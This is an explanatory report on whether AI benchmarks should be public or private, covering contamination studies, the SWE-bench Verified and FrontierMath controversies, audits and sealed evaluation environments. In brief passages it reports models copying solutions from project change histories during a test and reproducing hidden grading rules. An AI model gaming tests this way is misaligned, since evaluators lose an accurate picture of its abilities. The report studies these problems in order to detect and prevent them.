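Critics objected to the secrecy and the unequal access. Meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, complained in January 2025 that Epoch AI had not told many contributors about OpenAI's role. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said six mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know that OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

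Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied that the institute had made a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and Besiroglu wrote that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. The company had made only a verbal promise not to train on them.

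Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. For 50 of these, Epoch AI would give OpenAI the questions but withhold the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said that the institute could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen.

The 50 problems offer some protection because a developer who has only the questions can't train a model directly on the official answers, though it could pay mathematicians to solve them. But a model that scores 25% on just 50 problems could easily have a true success rate 12 percentage points higher or lower, so only a large advantage on the other 250 would stand out.

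In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 and got a score of about 10%. For the four months before that, the only available score had come from OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's result does not show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. The public model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have let its model use far more computing power, and the two tests used different versions of the problem set.

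Publishing all the problems would have prevented the unequal access, but it would also have exposed them to every developer. Epoch AI could have addressed most of the criticism without making the problems any less secret by telling contributors and readers from the start who was paying and who could see the solutions. The mathematicians could then have decided whether to take part, and readers could have taken this into account when judging the 25% score.

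### Should publicly funded models have to report their scores?

The rules so far apply to people who build tests, but a proposal from India would apply to people who build models with public support. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked for published results from the 12 organisations that the government's IndiaAI Mission had chosen to develop language models and other large AI models. They searched technical reports, model descriptions and leaderboards in August 2026 and ran no tests themselves.

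Only one organisation, Sarvam AI, had published results across several kinds of task. According to the paper's text, one other had limited results and ten had none in the areas covered, but the paper's table lists two with limited results, which leaves nine with none. Some of these organisations had not yet released a model, so a lack of published results does not mean that their work is poor.

Sarvam AI's openness also shows why other organisations might prefer not to publish their scores. Its largest model scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, two older tests that no longer separate the best systems. On Humanity's Last Exam, with software tools allowed, it scored 11.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 64.7%. A newspaper could use that gap to embarrass Sarvam AI, but could not do the same to an organisation that had published no scores.

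Agarwal and Jain see a reasonable case for making disclosure a condition of substantial public support. The government would set a list of benchmarks and review it regularly. Developers would have to report their scores on all of them, along with the version of each test, the prompts and any tools the model used. Outside evaluators would run at least some of the tests, and developers would repeat them when they updated a model.

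With a fixed list, developers would no longer benefit from staying silent, because every supported organisation would be asked the same questions. It would also stop developers from reporting only the tests that suit them. The outside testing may matter even more. In six of the eight areas in the survey, including Indian languages, Agarwal and Jain found only scores that developers had reported themselves. India is paying for models that work well in its own languages, and foreign evaluators have less reason to test for that.

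The proposal would require scores and methods but not item-level results, so an outsider could not check whether a model with a good average fails in, for example, a less common language. It also leaves open whether the required tests should be public. If they are, developers can train for them. Agarwal works for an Indian government agency, which may help the idea get considered, but as of August 2026 it was only a proposal.

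### Where grant conditions stop

A funder can set conditions only for work it pays for. NIH's policy applies even if NIH pays for just part of a project, so a company can't cancel the duty to share by paying for the rest. But the policy doesn't cover a benchmark that a company pays for alone, or a company's evaluation of its own product, which is often what outsiders most want to see.

Researchers also cannot legally spend NIH money after a grant ends, and UKRI pays only for costs incurred before the end date. NIH lets researchers pay a repository in advance to store their data for years, which is enough for a file that never needs to change. But a legal benchmark needs regular updates, because courts and legislatures keep changing the right answers. If a lawyer charging $150 an hour spent 15 minutes a year rechecking each of the 500 questions, the annual cost would be $18,750. Without a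 new grant to pay for this, the questions would stay online while more of their answers became wrong.

Funders can impose conditions only on research they fund. Guha and colleagues expect cuts to US federal research funding to make it even harder for academics to pay for legal benchmarks. They also doubt that state governments have the money to fill the gap by setting up agencies to test legal AI. The small targeted grants they recommend could keep some of this work going. A team that loses its public funding might also turn to an AI company, but would then have to negotiate for the right to publish its questions or even name its sponsor.

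## How much does publication spoil a benchmark?

When a conference or funder requires a team to publish its 500 legal questions, the team also gives them to every company whose products it wants to test. The cost per usable round calculated earlier depends on how soon contamination spoils the scores.

### Three ways a test loses its value

| Route | With the legal questions | Does secrecy stop it? |
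|---|---|---|
| Accidental copying | A company collects the file along with millions of other web pages | Only if the material was not already online |
| Deliberate training | A company trains its model on the questions and answers | Yes, unless someone leaks them |
| Tuning to the style | A company trains its model on thousands of similar questions | Only partly |

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" for cases where test items enter the training data, which covers the first two routes. It calls the third "benchmaxxing".

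A developer cannot undo accidental copying just by deleting exact copies of the questions from the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions may remain and still point to the right answer.

Secrecy protects a benchmark least against tuning. A developer who knows that a test consists of rubric-marked questions on tenancy law can pay lawyers to write more of them. Publishing the design while hiding the questions, as Truong and colleagues recommend, makes this easier. Tuning isn't necessarily bad, since a model trained on thousands of new tenancy questions may become better at tenancy law. It is a problem when the gains do not carry over to other work. *Don’t Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* found that optimising models for SWE-bench, a popular programming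 test, brought little or no improvement on other coding tasks.

### How researchers measure contamination

One older method is to write new questions that resemble the public ones and see whether scores fall. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with a public set of school maths problems. Truong and colleagues mention a simpler comparison from 2023, in which GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of 10 recent ones.

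A model's lower score on new questions is only indirect evidence that publication spoiled the original benchmark, because the new questions may be harder. Testing a model that finished training before the original questions came out can help. If its score falls just as much, difficulty is the likelier explanation.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports more direct evidence. The researchers studied four base models, which are language models trained on large amounts of text but not yet trained further to be chatbots. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt. One reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming problem.

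The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the whole question, any options and the reference answer matched, ignoring capital letters and spacing. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
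| GPQA-Main (advanced science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four developers could download the same tests, yet the leak rates differ enormously. Publication therefore makes contamination possible, but the amount probably depends on how carefully a developer filters its training data. A model with a leak rate of zero may still have been trained on test questions, because a model can learn from a question without being able to recite it.

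The researchers then recalculated the scores, counting every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

This correction is very harsh, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked items without having seen them. The published figures allow a gentler one that leaves the leaked items out:

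accuracy on the other items = corrected score ÷ share of items that did not leak.

On GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91% to 17% under the researchers' rule. But only 19.9% of the items had not leaked, so it got about 86% of those right. On OpenBookQA, the same calculation gives 97%, against an original score of 98.6%. These figures may be too high, since ERNIE could also have memorised some of the other items. The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but ERNIE's fall to last place may result largely from the scoring rule.

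### What exposure does to a score

To measure the effect properly, a researcher has to control which answers a model sees. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) did this with 2,048 invented groups of programming tasks. Each task offered four plausible values, such as four thresholds for a filter, and nothing in the task showed which was right. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the answers to half the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. For every task, Singh could then compare a version that had seen the answer with one that had not.

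Without exposure to the answers, the models were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. When Singh reworded the tasks, the gain was 3.2 to 10.3 points. When Singh also changed the names and structure of the data, it was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Rewriting a leaked test therefore doesn't fully remove the effect of exposure.

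Subtracting these figures from a real benchmark score would be a mistake, because Singh repeated each answer many times in training and the tasks were impossible to solve by reasoning. On a normal test, a model that already knows the law gains nothing from having memorised the answer.

### Contamination in tests of AI agents

The clearest sign that a benchmark has leaked may be an AI agent that reproduces a hidden grading rule. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of tests in which agents work at a computer's command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The hidden tests check vocal ranges that the instructions don't mention. When researchers asked the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges.

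Vocal ranges are fairly standard in choral music, so the model could have guessed correctly in this example. But *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found apparent hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automated judge identified these cases, so some may be mistakes. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the problem, also edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules. The model kept following the old rule, which is harder to explain as a guess.

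Tuning is harder to prove. MaxxBench makes small changes to 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. On the modified tasks, the success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's tasks were written from scratch and their solutions were never added to the original software projects, which makes accidental copying less likely. The models may be too closely fitted to this kind of task, or the changes may have made the tasks harder. The similar falls for both models are consistent with either explanation.

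### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks in which an AI system has to fix a bug in real software. The tasks come from 12 open-source projects, where anyone can read the original bug report and the programmer's fix. The system is given the report and the faulty code, and its fix must pass hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to remove unfair ones. The benchmark became a standard test for new models.

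In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other companies to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

The first is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the tasks. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI does not say how many of the 500 tasks the models had memorized, so its examples prove contamination but do not show how much it raised the scores.

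Keeping the 500 tasks secret would not have prevented this, because the fault reports and fixes were already online. On one task, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software introduced a setting called `edit_only`. The tests required that setting, but the task description didn't state this explicitly. GPT-5.2 could have learned about it from the software's release notes without seeing the benchmark.

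The second reason is that many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests rejected correct solutions because they required particular details. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

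About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement. The two problems also made each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix knows which function name to use, while a better programmer who has never seen it may fail. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

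Outsiders could check the faulty tests only because the data were open. Anyone who doubts the `get_annotation` example can compare the task description with the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed", based on the institute's own review. If the tasks and tests had been private, outsiders would have seen scores level off near 80% and might have concluded that AI systems had stopped getting better at programming. The correction still came slowly, after companies had been quoting scores on the benchmark for about 18 months.

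OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best success rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, only a few months after the recommendation, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew it, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, which could lower scores, and others were so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass, which could raise them.

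The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories during the test. This differs from contamination because the model doesn't need to have seen the answer in training. A benchmark's owner can prevent such copying by removing the history from the files the model receives, whether or not the benchmark is public.

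### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

The strongest evidence against secrecy is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 language benchmarks, 56 public and 4 private. It classed 29 as highly saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between the public and private ones. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say that private test sets have "no protective effect" once developers know what kind of questions to expect.

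They measure saturation with an index that compares the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap could vary by chance:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*].

An index near 1 means the top five systems are too close to tell apart, and Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high. They set *n* to the square root of the number of test items, rather than the usual full number, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results.

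This choice matters a great deal. Suppose that the best system scores 0.90 and the fifth best 0.86 on a test with 400 items.

| | With the square root | With all items |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error | 0.103 | 0.023 |
| R | 0.39 | 1.74 |
| Saturation index | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Level | High | Low |

The scores and the test are the same in both columns, but the benchmark goes from highly saturated to barely saturated. Akhtar and colleagues report a similar problem in their own data. When they used the full number of items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed at the same saturation level, although their ranking by saturation changed little (a correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore much more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated, and the count of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on the square root.

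Their finding that larger tests are less saturated is also partly a result of the formula, because a larger *n* reduces the standard error and so lowers the index.

A high index does not necessarily mean that a test has become too easy, either. LiveBench, whose owners regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though the best systems score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, since better models may still score higher. But the index treats the highest score so far as the ceiling, so it can't be used to tell stagnation from saturation.

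The finding about private tests has two further weaknesses. First, four private benchmarks are too few. If secrecy made no difference, each would have roughly a 48% chance of being highly saturated, like the sample as a whole. The chance that none of the four would be is

0.52⁴ ≈ 7%.

So even if all four private benchmarks had remained unsaturated, a simple count would not have met the usual 5% standard for ruling out chance. Akhtar and colleagues also compared the index values, which uses more of the information, but they still had only four private benchmarks. They did not find a benefit from secrecy, which is much weaker than showing that there is none.

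Second, the index measures saturation, not contamination. A private test can become saturated because the leading models have all learned to do the task. Contamination can also make a test look less saturated. If the best system in the example had memorised the answers and scored 0.99 instead of 0.90, the index would fall from 0.86 to 0.07, and the benchmark would appear to separate the systems very well.

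Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark owners to use larger tests, harder items and regular updates rather than rely on secrecy alone. They found that benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the comparison is uncertain because the groups differed in age overall. The finding suggests that in fields such as law and medicine, expert writing, which is the expensive part of a benchmark, may also be what keeps it useful for longer.

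### The economic case for hiding the questions

Truong and colleagues base their case for secrecy partly on the economic theory of strategic classification, which deals with people who know how they will be judged and can change their behaviour to get a better result. For example, a borrower who knows a bank's formula might open an extra account to raise their credit score without becoming any more likely to repay. Similarly, a developer who knows the test can raise a model's score without making the model more useful. If the benchmark's owner draws questions at random from a hidden pool, the developer can't prepare for particular ones.

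An owner can also hide how much each part of the test counts. Truong and colleagues describe a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which the person being judged knows the two possible sets of weights but not which will apply. Suppose a developer can spend 100 hours improving a model's legal research or its drafting, and each hour adds one point to that skill. The owner will toss a coin to decide which skill counts for 80% of the score and which for 20%.

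| Hours on research | Hours on drafting | Score if research counts for 80% | Score if drafting counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both plans give an average of 50, but the second carries no risk, so a cautious developer will work on both skills. If the owner instead announced equal weights, a developer who found research slightly easier to improve would spend all 100 hours on it.

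The method works only if developers dislike risk. A company that can test several models privately and publish only the best score, as Chatbot Arena allowed, may prefer to gamble. It could train one model for research and another for drafting, then release whichever scored 80.

The broader argument for secrecy fails if developers respond to a known test by improving their products instead of gaming it. For example, if a public benchmark shows that chatbots often get eviction deadlines wrong, and developers then teach their models the correct ones, tenants benefit sooner than they would have if the questions had been hidden. The coding studies suggest that preparing for a test often brings little wider benefit, but law may be different, because a model that memorises a correct deadline has learned something a tenant needs.

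Secrecy can also backfire when developers have to guess what a test rewards. Truong and colleagues cite research on this "price of opacity", which found that a hidden scoring rule can be less accurate than a public one if its owner doesn't know what people believe about it. A company might spend months making its chatbot's legal answers longer because it wrongly thinks graders prefer long ones. Groups that can pool what they learn from their scores can also work out hidden rules more easily, so a company that has entered dozens of models may know much more about a private test than a newcomer. An owner can reduce both problems by publishing the topics and the grading principles, but this also makes it easier to tune models to the test.

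### When the test itself is dangerous

Some tests have to stay private because their contents are dangerous. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, evaluators may have to write questions and answers that would themselves help that person. Publishing them could cause harm even if no developer trained on them, and the danger may remain long after the test is out of date. The owner therefore can't release the old questions once a new set is ready, as the owner of a benchmark of legal questions could. The models' answers may have to stay private too. But this rarely justifies hiding everything, because the owner can usually still publish the general type of risk, the test writers' qualifications, and an overall result. A company could also use danger as an excuse to hide a weak test, so someone it did not choose should confirm that the content is dangerous.

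## Can a private benchmark be checked by outsiders?

Private testing has spread well beyond dangerous subjects. The Intelligence Index, a ranking of language models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of nine benchmarks. On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version in which, for the first time, most of the weight falls on benchmarks with private questions or answers. The firm's description of its method, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, gives these weights:

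| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research problems in physics | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in business software | 5% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | No |
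| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work at a computer's command line | 10% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | No |

The private share of the index is now 60%, up from 40% in early September. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the 40% share as double that of the previous version. The firm says it increased the share to make the index harder for AI developers to game.

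When the October version of the index came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 58 points to 57. Private benchmarks make up 60% of the index, so the lead would disappear if Claude's average on them were about 1.7 points too high (1 ÷ 0.6). Outsiders can rerun the public 40%, but they can't check the private benchmarks for an error of that size.

### What can go wrong out of sight

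A benchmark's answer key may be wrong. In October, Artificial Analysis revised what it called "ambiguous or erroneous questions" in AA-Omniscience. Some of that benchmark's questions had been public, but only the firm and the people it worked with could have found errors in the rest.

Experts make mistakes even in their own speciality. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists, each with an answer that software can check. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several, but when the researchers went back to the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If four solutions were corrected, for example, its first score would have been 45, or 90% instead of 98%.

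The researchers found these errors themselves, and anyone can now download the problems and look for more. The owner of a private benchmark could make the same check, but outsiders would not know whether it had. A published score looks the same whether the model or the key was wrong. (Rechecking only a model's failures also misses questions on which the model and the expert made the same mistake.)

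This matters for CritPt, which makes up a tenth of the index. AI agents score higher on TheoPhysEval than on some other physics benchmarks, although Chandra and colleagues, who created it, think its problems are more advanced than those in collections such as CritPt. They cite research suggesting that some physics benchmarks grade answers inaccurately. CritPt's makers have since revised it, but outsiders cannot compare the hidden answers with their own, so they cannot tell whether a low score means that the problems are hard or that the benchmark still contains errors.

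A benchmark can also mislead when every answer in its answer key is correct. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two equally good models that each solve half of all possible questions. If the benchmark's owner builds a test from questions that model A solves and model B fails, A scores 100% and B scores zero. An owner with a financial interest in A could do this deliberately, and a milder form can happen by accident. Wohnig and colleagues object that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept only questions that five chosen models had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against newer models. Critics could raise this objection because they knew how the makers had selected the questions.

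Finally, the questions may leak while the owner is using them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers receives every question an evaluator sends. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of research papers which estimated that evaluators had exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks this way. The estimate counts items sent under terms that let the company use them, but the company may not have trained on them. A contract can forbid training on the questions, but evaluators cannot easily confirm that the developer has complied. For FrontierMath, OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on them.

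### Publishing the design

Truong and colleagues compare several existing tests with their proposal for private content and a public design, and the results are mixed.

The SAT is the most encouraging case. The College Board's studies of how well scores predict university grades cover different demographic groups, and outside specialists monitor how individual questions perform. But two other features of the SAT also help outsiders. Universities can compare the scores with their own students' grades, which the College Board does not control. And students read the questions when they sit the exam, so thousands of people could notice a badly flawed one.

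AI buyers could use the first of these checks. A law firm, for example, could compare a private ranking of legal tools with its own lawyers' experience, much as the Michigan hospital compared Epic's sepsis scores with its patients' outcomes. But a private AI benchmark has no equivalent of the students who take an exam. It is also harder to keep secret, because a developer's servers can record every question, while a student remembers only a few.

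NIST's face recognition tests show how much an owner can reveal without releasing its data. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on images that it often keeps secret even after the test. Two of its standard measures are the false match rate, how often the software treats two different people as the same person, and the false non-match rate, how often it fails to recognise that two images show the same person.

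A tester that has recorded each person's demographic group can calculate the error rate for each group separately:

false match rate = false matches ÷ comparisons between different people.

Suppose a face recognition program makes 10 false matches per million comparisons in one group and 100 in another. The tester can name the program and publish both rates without showing anyone's face. In 2019, NIST published a study of how race, age and sex affect face recognition.

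Readers of such a study learn about the difference but cannot investigate it. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits separately to test whether poor photographs explained the errors they had found. Only NIST can make that kind of comparison with its tests. Outsiders also cannot look for failures in a group that NIST has not recorded.

NIST's example fits the proposal less well than it seems to. Truong and colleagues rate NIST's design as only moderately open, because outsiders see little of the specific tasks, but they rate trust in NIST as high. They say NIST is credible largely because it is a government institute with no commercial stake in the results. This suggests that a benchmark owner's independence may matter more than how much of the design it publishes.

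Specialists write unpublished questions for Scale AI's SEAL leaderboard in fields such as coding and mathematics, and the company excludes models that may already have seen them. Truong and colleagues praise Scale AI for sharing its methodology but rate the openness of the leaderboard's design as low to moderate, because the company reveals only broad categories of task.

The larger problem is that Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers. If the same people write similar tasks for clients and for the leaderboard, the clients' models will have an advantage even without seeing the test questions. Publishing the full design would not remove that advantage. An outsider would have to compare the test questions with the training data to measure it, and both are secret.

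A published design shows only the plan for a benchmark, so outsiders need a way to check whether the questions follow that plan, even when the owner is honest and independent.

### Opening a random sample

Suppose that the owner of the 500 legal questions claims that at least 95% of them have correct answer keys. Rajore and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research India, describe how an auditor could test such a claim while seeing only part of the set:

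1. The owner uses a program to turn each question and its key into a code, known as a cryptographic commitment. The code does not reveal the text, and the owner cannot later produce a different text that fits it.
2. The owner gives the auditor all 500 codes.
3. The auditor picks 50 of them at random.
4. The owner reveals those 50 questions and keys, and the auditor confirms that they match the codes.
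5. An expert checks the 50 for faults.

The codes work like locked boxes. Without them, the owner could wait to hear which questions the auditor wanted and then quietly correct those.

If 5% of the items are faulty, each draw has a 95% chance of picking a sound one. The chance that 50 draws include at least one faulty item is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

(For a set of only 500 it is about 93%, because the auditor never draws the same question twice.) Rajore and colleagues use an example with 100 draws, in which the chance of missing the problem falls to 0.6%. Smaller fault rates are harder to detect:

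| Share of faulty items | Chance of finding one with 50 draws | With 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% |

If 1% of the answers in a benchmark's answer key were wrong, an auditor who checked 50 questions would probably miss the errors. An error rate that small can be enough to change which model ranks first.

The calculation also assumes that the expert recognises every fault. If the expert notices only half of them, the 92% falls to 72%. This is a realistic worry because the physicists who contributed to TheoPhysEval overlooked errors in their own solutions.

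A sample is especially likely to miss faults in a small subgroup. Suppose that five of the 500 questions concern tenants in mobile homes and that all five answer keys are wrong. An auditor who samples 50 questions has only about a 40% chance of drawing any of the five. An auditor who does draw one will probably see no other errors and conclude that the benchmark is about 98% sound. A chatbot that gives these tenants correct advice will still score zero on their questions. The auditor could instead open a few questions from every topic, but only if the owner had labelled the questions by topic and someone had thought to make mobile homes a topic.

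A sample also wouldn't reveal the bias in Wohnig and colleagues' example, where the owner picked questions that favoured model A, because each question is sound and the fault lies in the selection. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also run a program over the whole hidden set and see only its result. The program could count the questions on each topic, or test whether several models fail in suspicious patterns.

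The public may see only the auditor's verdict, so it has to trust the auditor's judgement and independence. The owner also has to trust the auditor not to leak the opened questions. If the auditor published all 50, replacing them at the earlier price of $450 each would cost $22,500.

Everyone also has to trust the owner not to show the auditor good questions and then test models on bad ones. To rule this out, the owner would have to prove that the test questions match the codes the auditor received. One way is to use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An easier way is to run the test in a sealed environment that checks the codes itself.

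### Running the test in a sealed environment

A sealed environment also guards against leaks through the developer's servers. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the chip encrypts everything in memory so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip uses a secret key built in by its manufacturer to sign a report on the software it is running. People elsewhere can check this report before sending any data.

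Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this method on August 27, 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's parameters and Google could not see the test prompts. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's older, lightweight models.

Two organisations tested it. The non-profit AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that belongs to the consortium MLCommons. These prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

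Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. One side rents and starts an enclave in a cloud data centre.
2. Both sides ask the chip for its signed report and check that the enclave is running the software they expect.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads the prompts and any analysis code.
4. Each side reads and approves the other's code. Either side may hide some of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
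5. The enclave runs the test and gives the results to whichever side, or sides, they have agreed on. It then shuts down.

The pilot did not fully carry out the fourth step because Gemini depends on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all the code that handled their prompts, and AVERI knew this when it went ahead with the pilot.

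In principle, a cloud company would have to conspire with the chip's manufacturer to read what is in an enclave. But here Google was both the cloud company and the model's developer, and its own service signed and verified the report on the software. The source code of the enclave's operating system is open, but outsiders cannot rebuild the exact version in use to confirm that it matches that code. An evaluator still has to trust Google, as well as Intel and NVIDIA, which made the chips.

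The arrangement still protects the prompts better than a contract alone. When a company stores the questions it receives, an engineer can copy them into a training set by accident. Someone at Google would have had to break the protection deliberately to do this.

In this pilot, the evaluator saw the model's answers because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them, but everyone else sees only what the participants choose to publish. The technical report gives no scores, and everyone who signed it works for an organisation that took part. The pilot is evidence that the method is workable, but the public has not yet learned anything from it about Gemini's safety.

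OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software, describes an earlier, lower-stakes trial in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried the same software with GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. At the speeds Rajore and colleagues measured for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a test of 5,153 items would take about four and a half minutes on an ordinary machine and three seconds longer in an enclave. A purely cryptographic method, which needs no trusted chip, would take more than 17 hours and send nearly 200,000 gigabytes between two computers. Trask and colleagues say the main delays now come from legal agreements and from the parties reading each other's code. They also note that the largest models will need many linked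 machines, which the pilot did not attempt.

An enclave can keep a benchmark's questions from leaking, but it doesn't fix bad questions, and it hides errors in the answer key from outsiders. An owner who wanted to reassure people about both leaks and errors would have to combine the enclave with a sampling audit.

### A sealed exam

*LLM Olympiad* proposes keeping the questions secret only until the test is over. The organisers would first publish the rules, including the time allowed and the format of the answers, but not the kinds of task. They would ask the public for difficult problems, and contributors could not enter a model. A small committee would choose the problems, encrypt them in a file and publish the file's fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file.

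Developers would then have to submit a final version of their model before seeing any of the problems. This would prevent them from testing dozens of variants on the exam and revealing only the best score, as Meta could on Chatbot Arena. The organisers would run every model with the same software, publish the scores, and then release the problems and the scoring code. If they found a bug during the test, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every model.

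Until the problems are released, outsiders have to trust the committee not to leak them, because the fingerprint can only prove that nobody changed them. After the release, outsiders can check each problem and answer key themselves. The proposal cites GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems that researchers later corrected, to show why this matters. Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

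The proposal states that its guarantees are weaker for commercial models. If a developer hands over the model itself, the organisers control everything that happens during the test. If the developer only provides access through its servers, it could switch versions or use undisclosed tools. The organisers could ask some questions twice and look for inconsistent answers, but that would not reliably catch a developer who cheated. They would therefore report results for the two types of access separately. A leak during the exam would do less damage than usual because the problems will soon be public.

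Nobody had run such an exam when the proposal appeared. The exam depends on experts contributing good problems that they cannot use elsewhere until it is over, and on organisers keeping those problems secret from companies that would gain a great deal from seeing them. A small set of problems might also favour some models by chance.

### Releasing everything or a part at a time

Instead of releasing the whole test after each round, an owner can retire and replace a fixed share of it. Wohnig and colleagues propose this for PeerBench, a testing platform of which they have built a prototype. Retired questions can become public, but they no longer count towards any score. Here is how the two approaches would work for the 500 legal questions if the owner replaced the oldest fifth each time:

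| | Release all | Replace a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| New questions for each later round | 500 | 100 |
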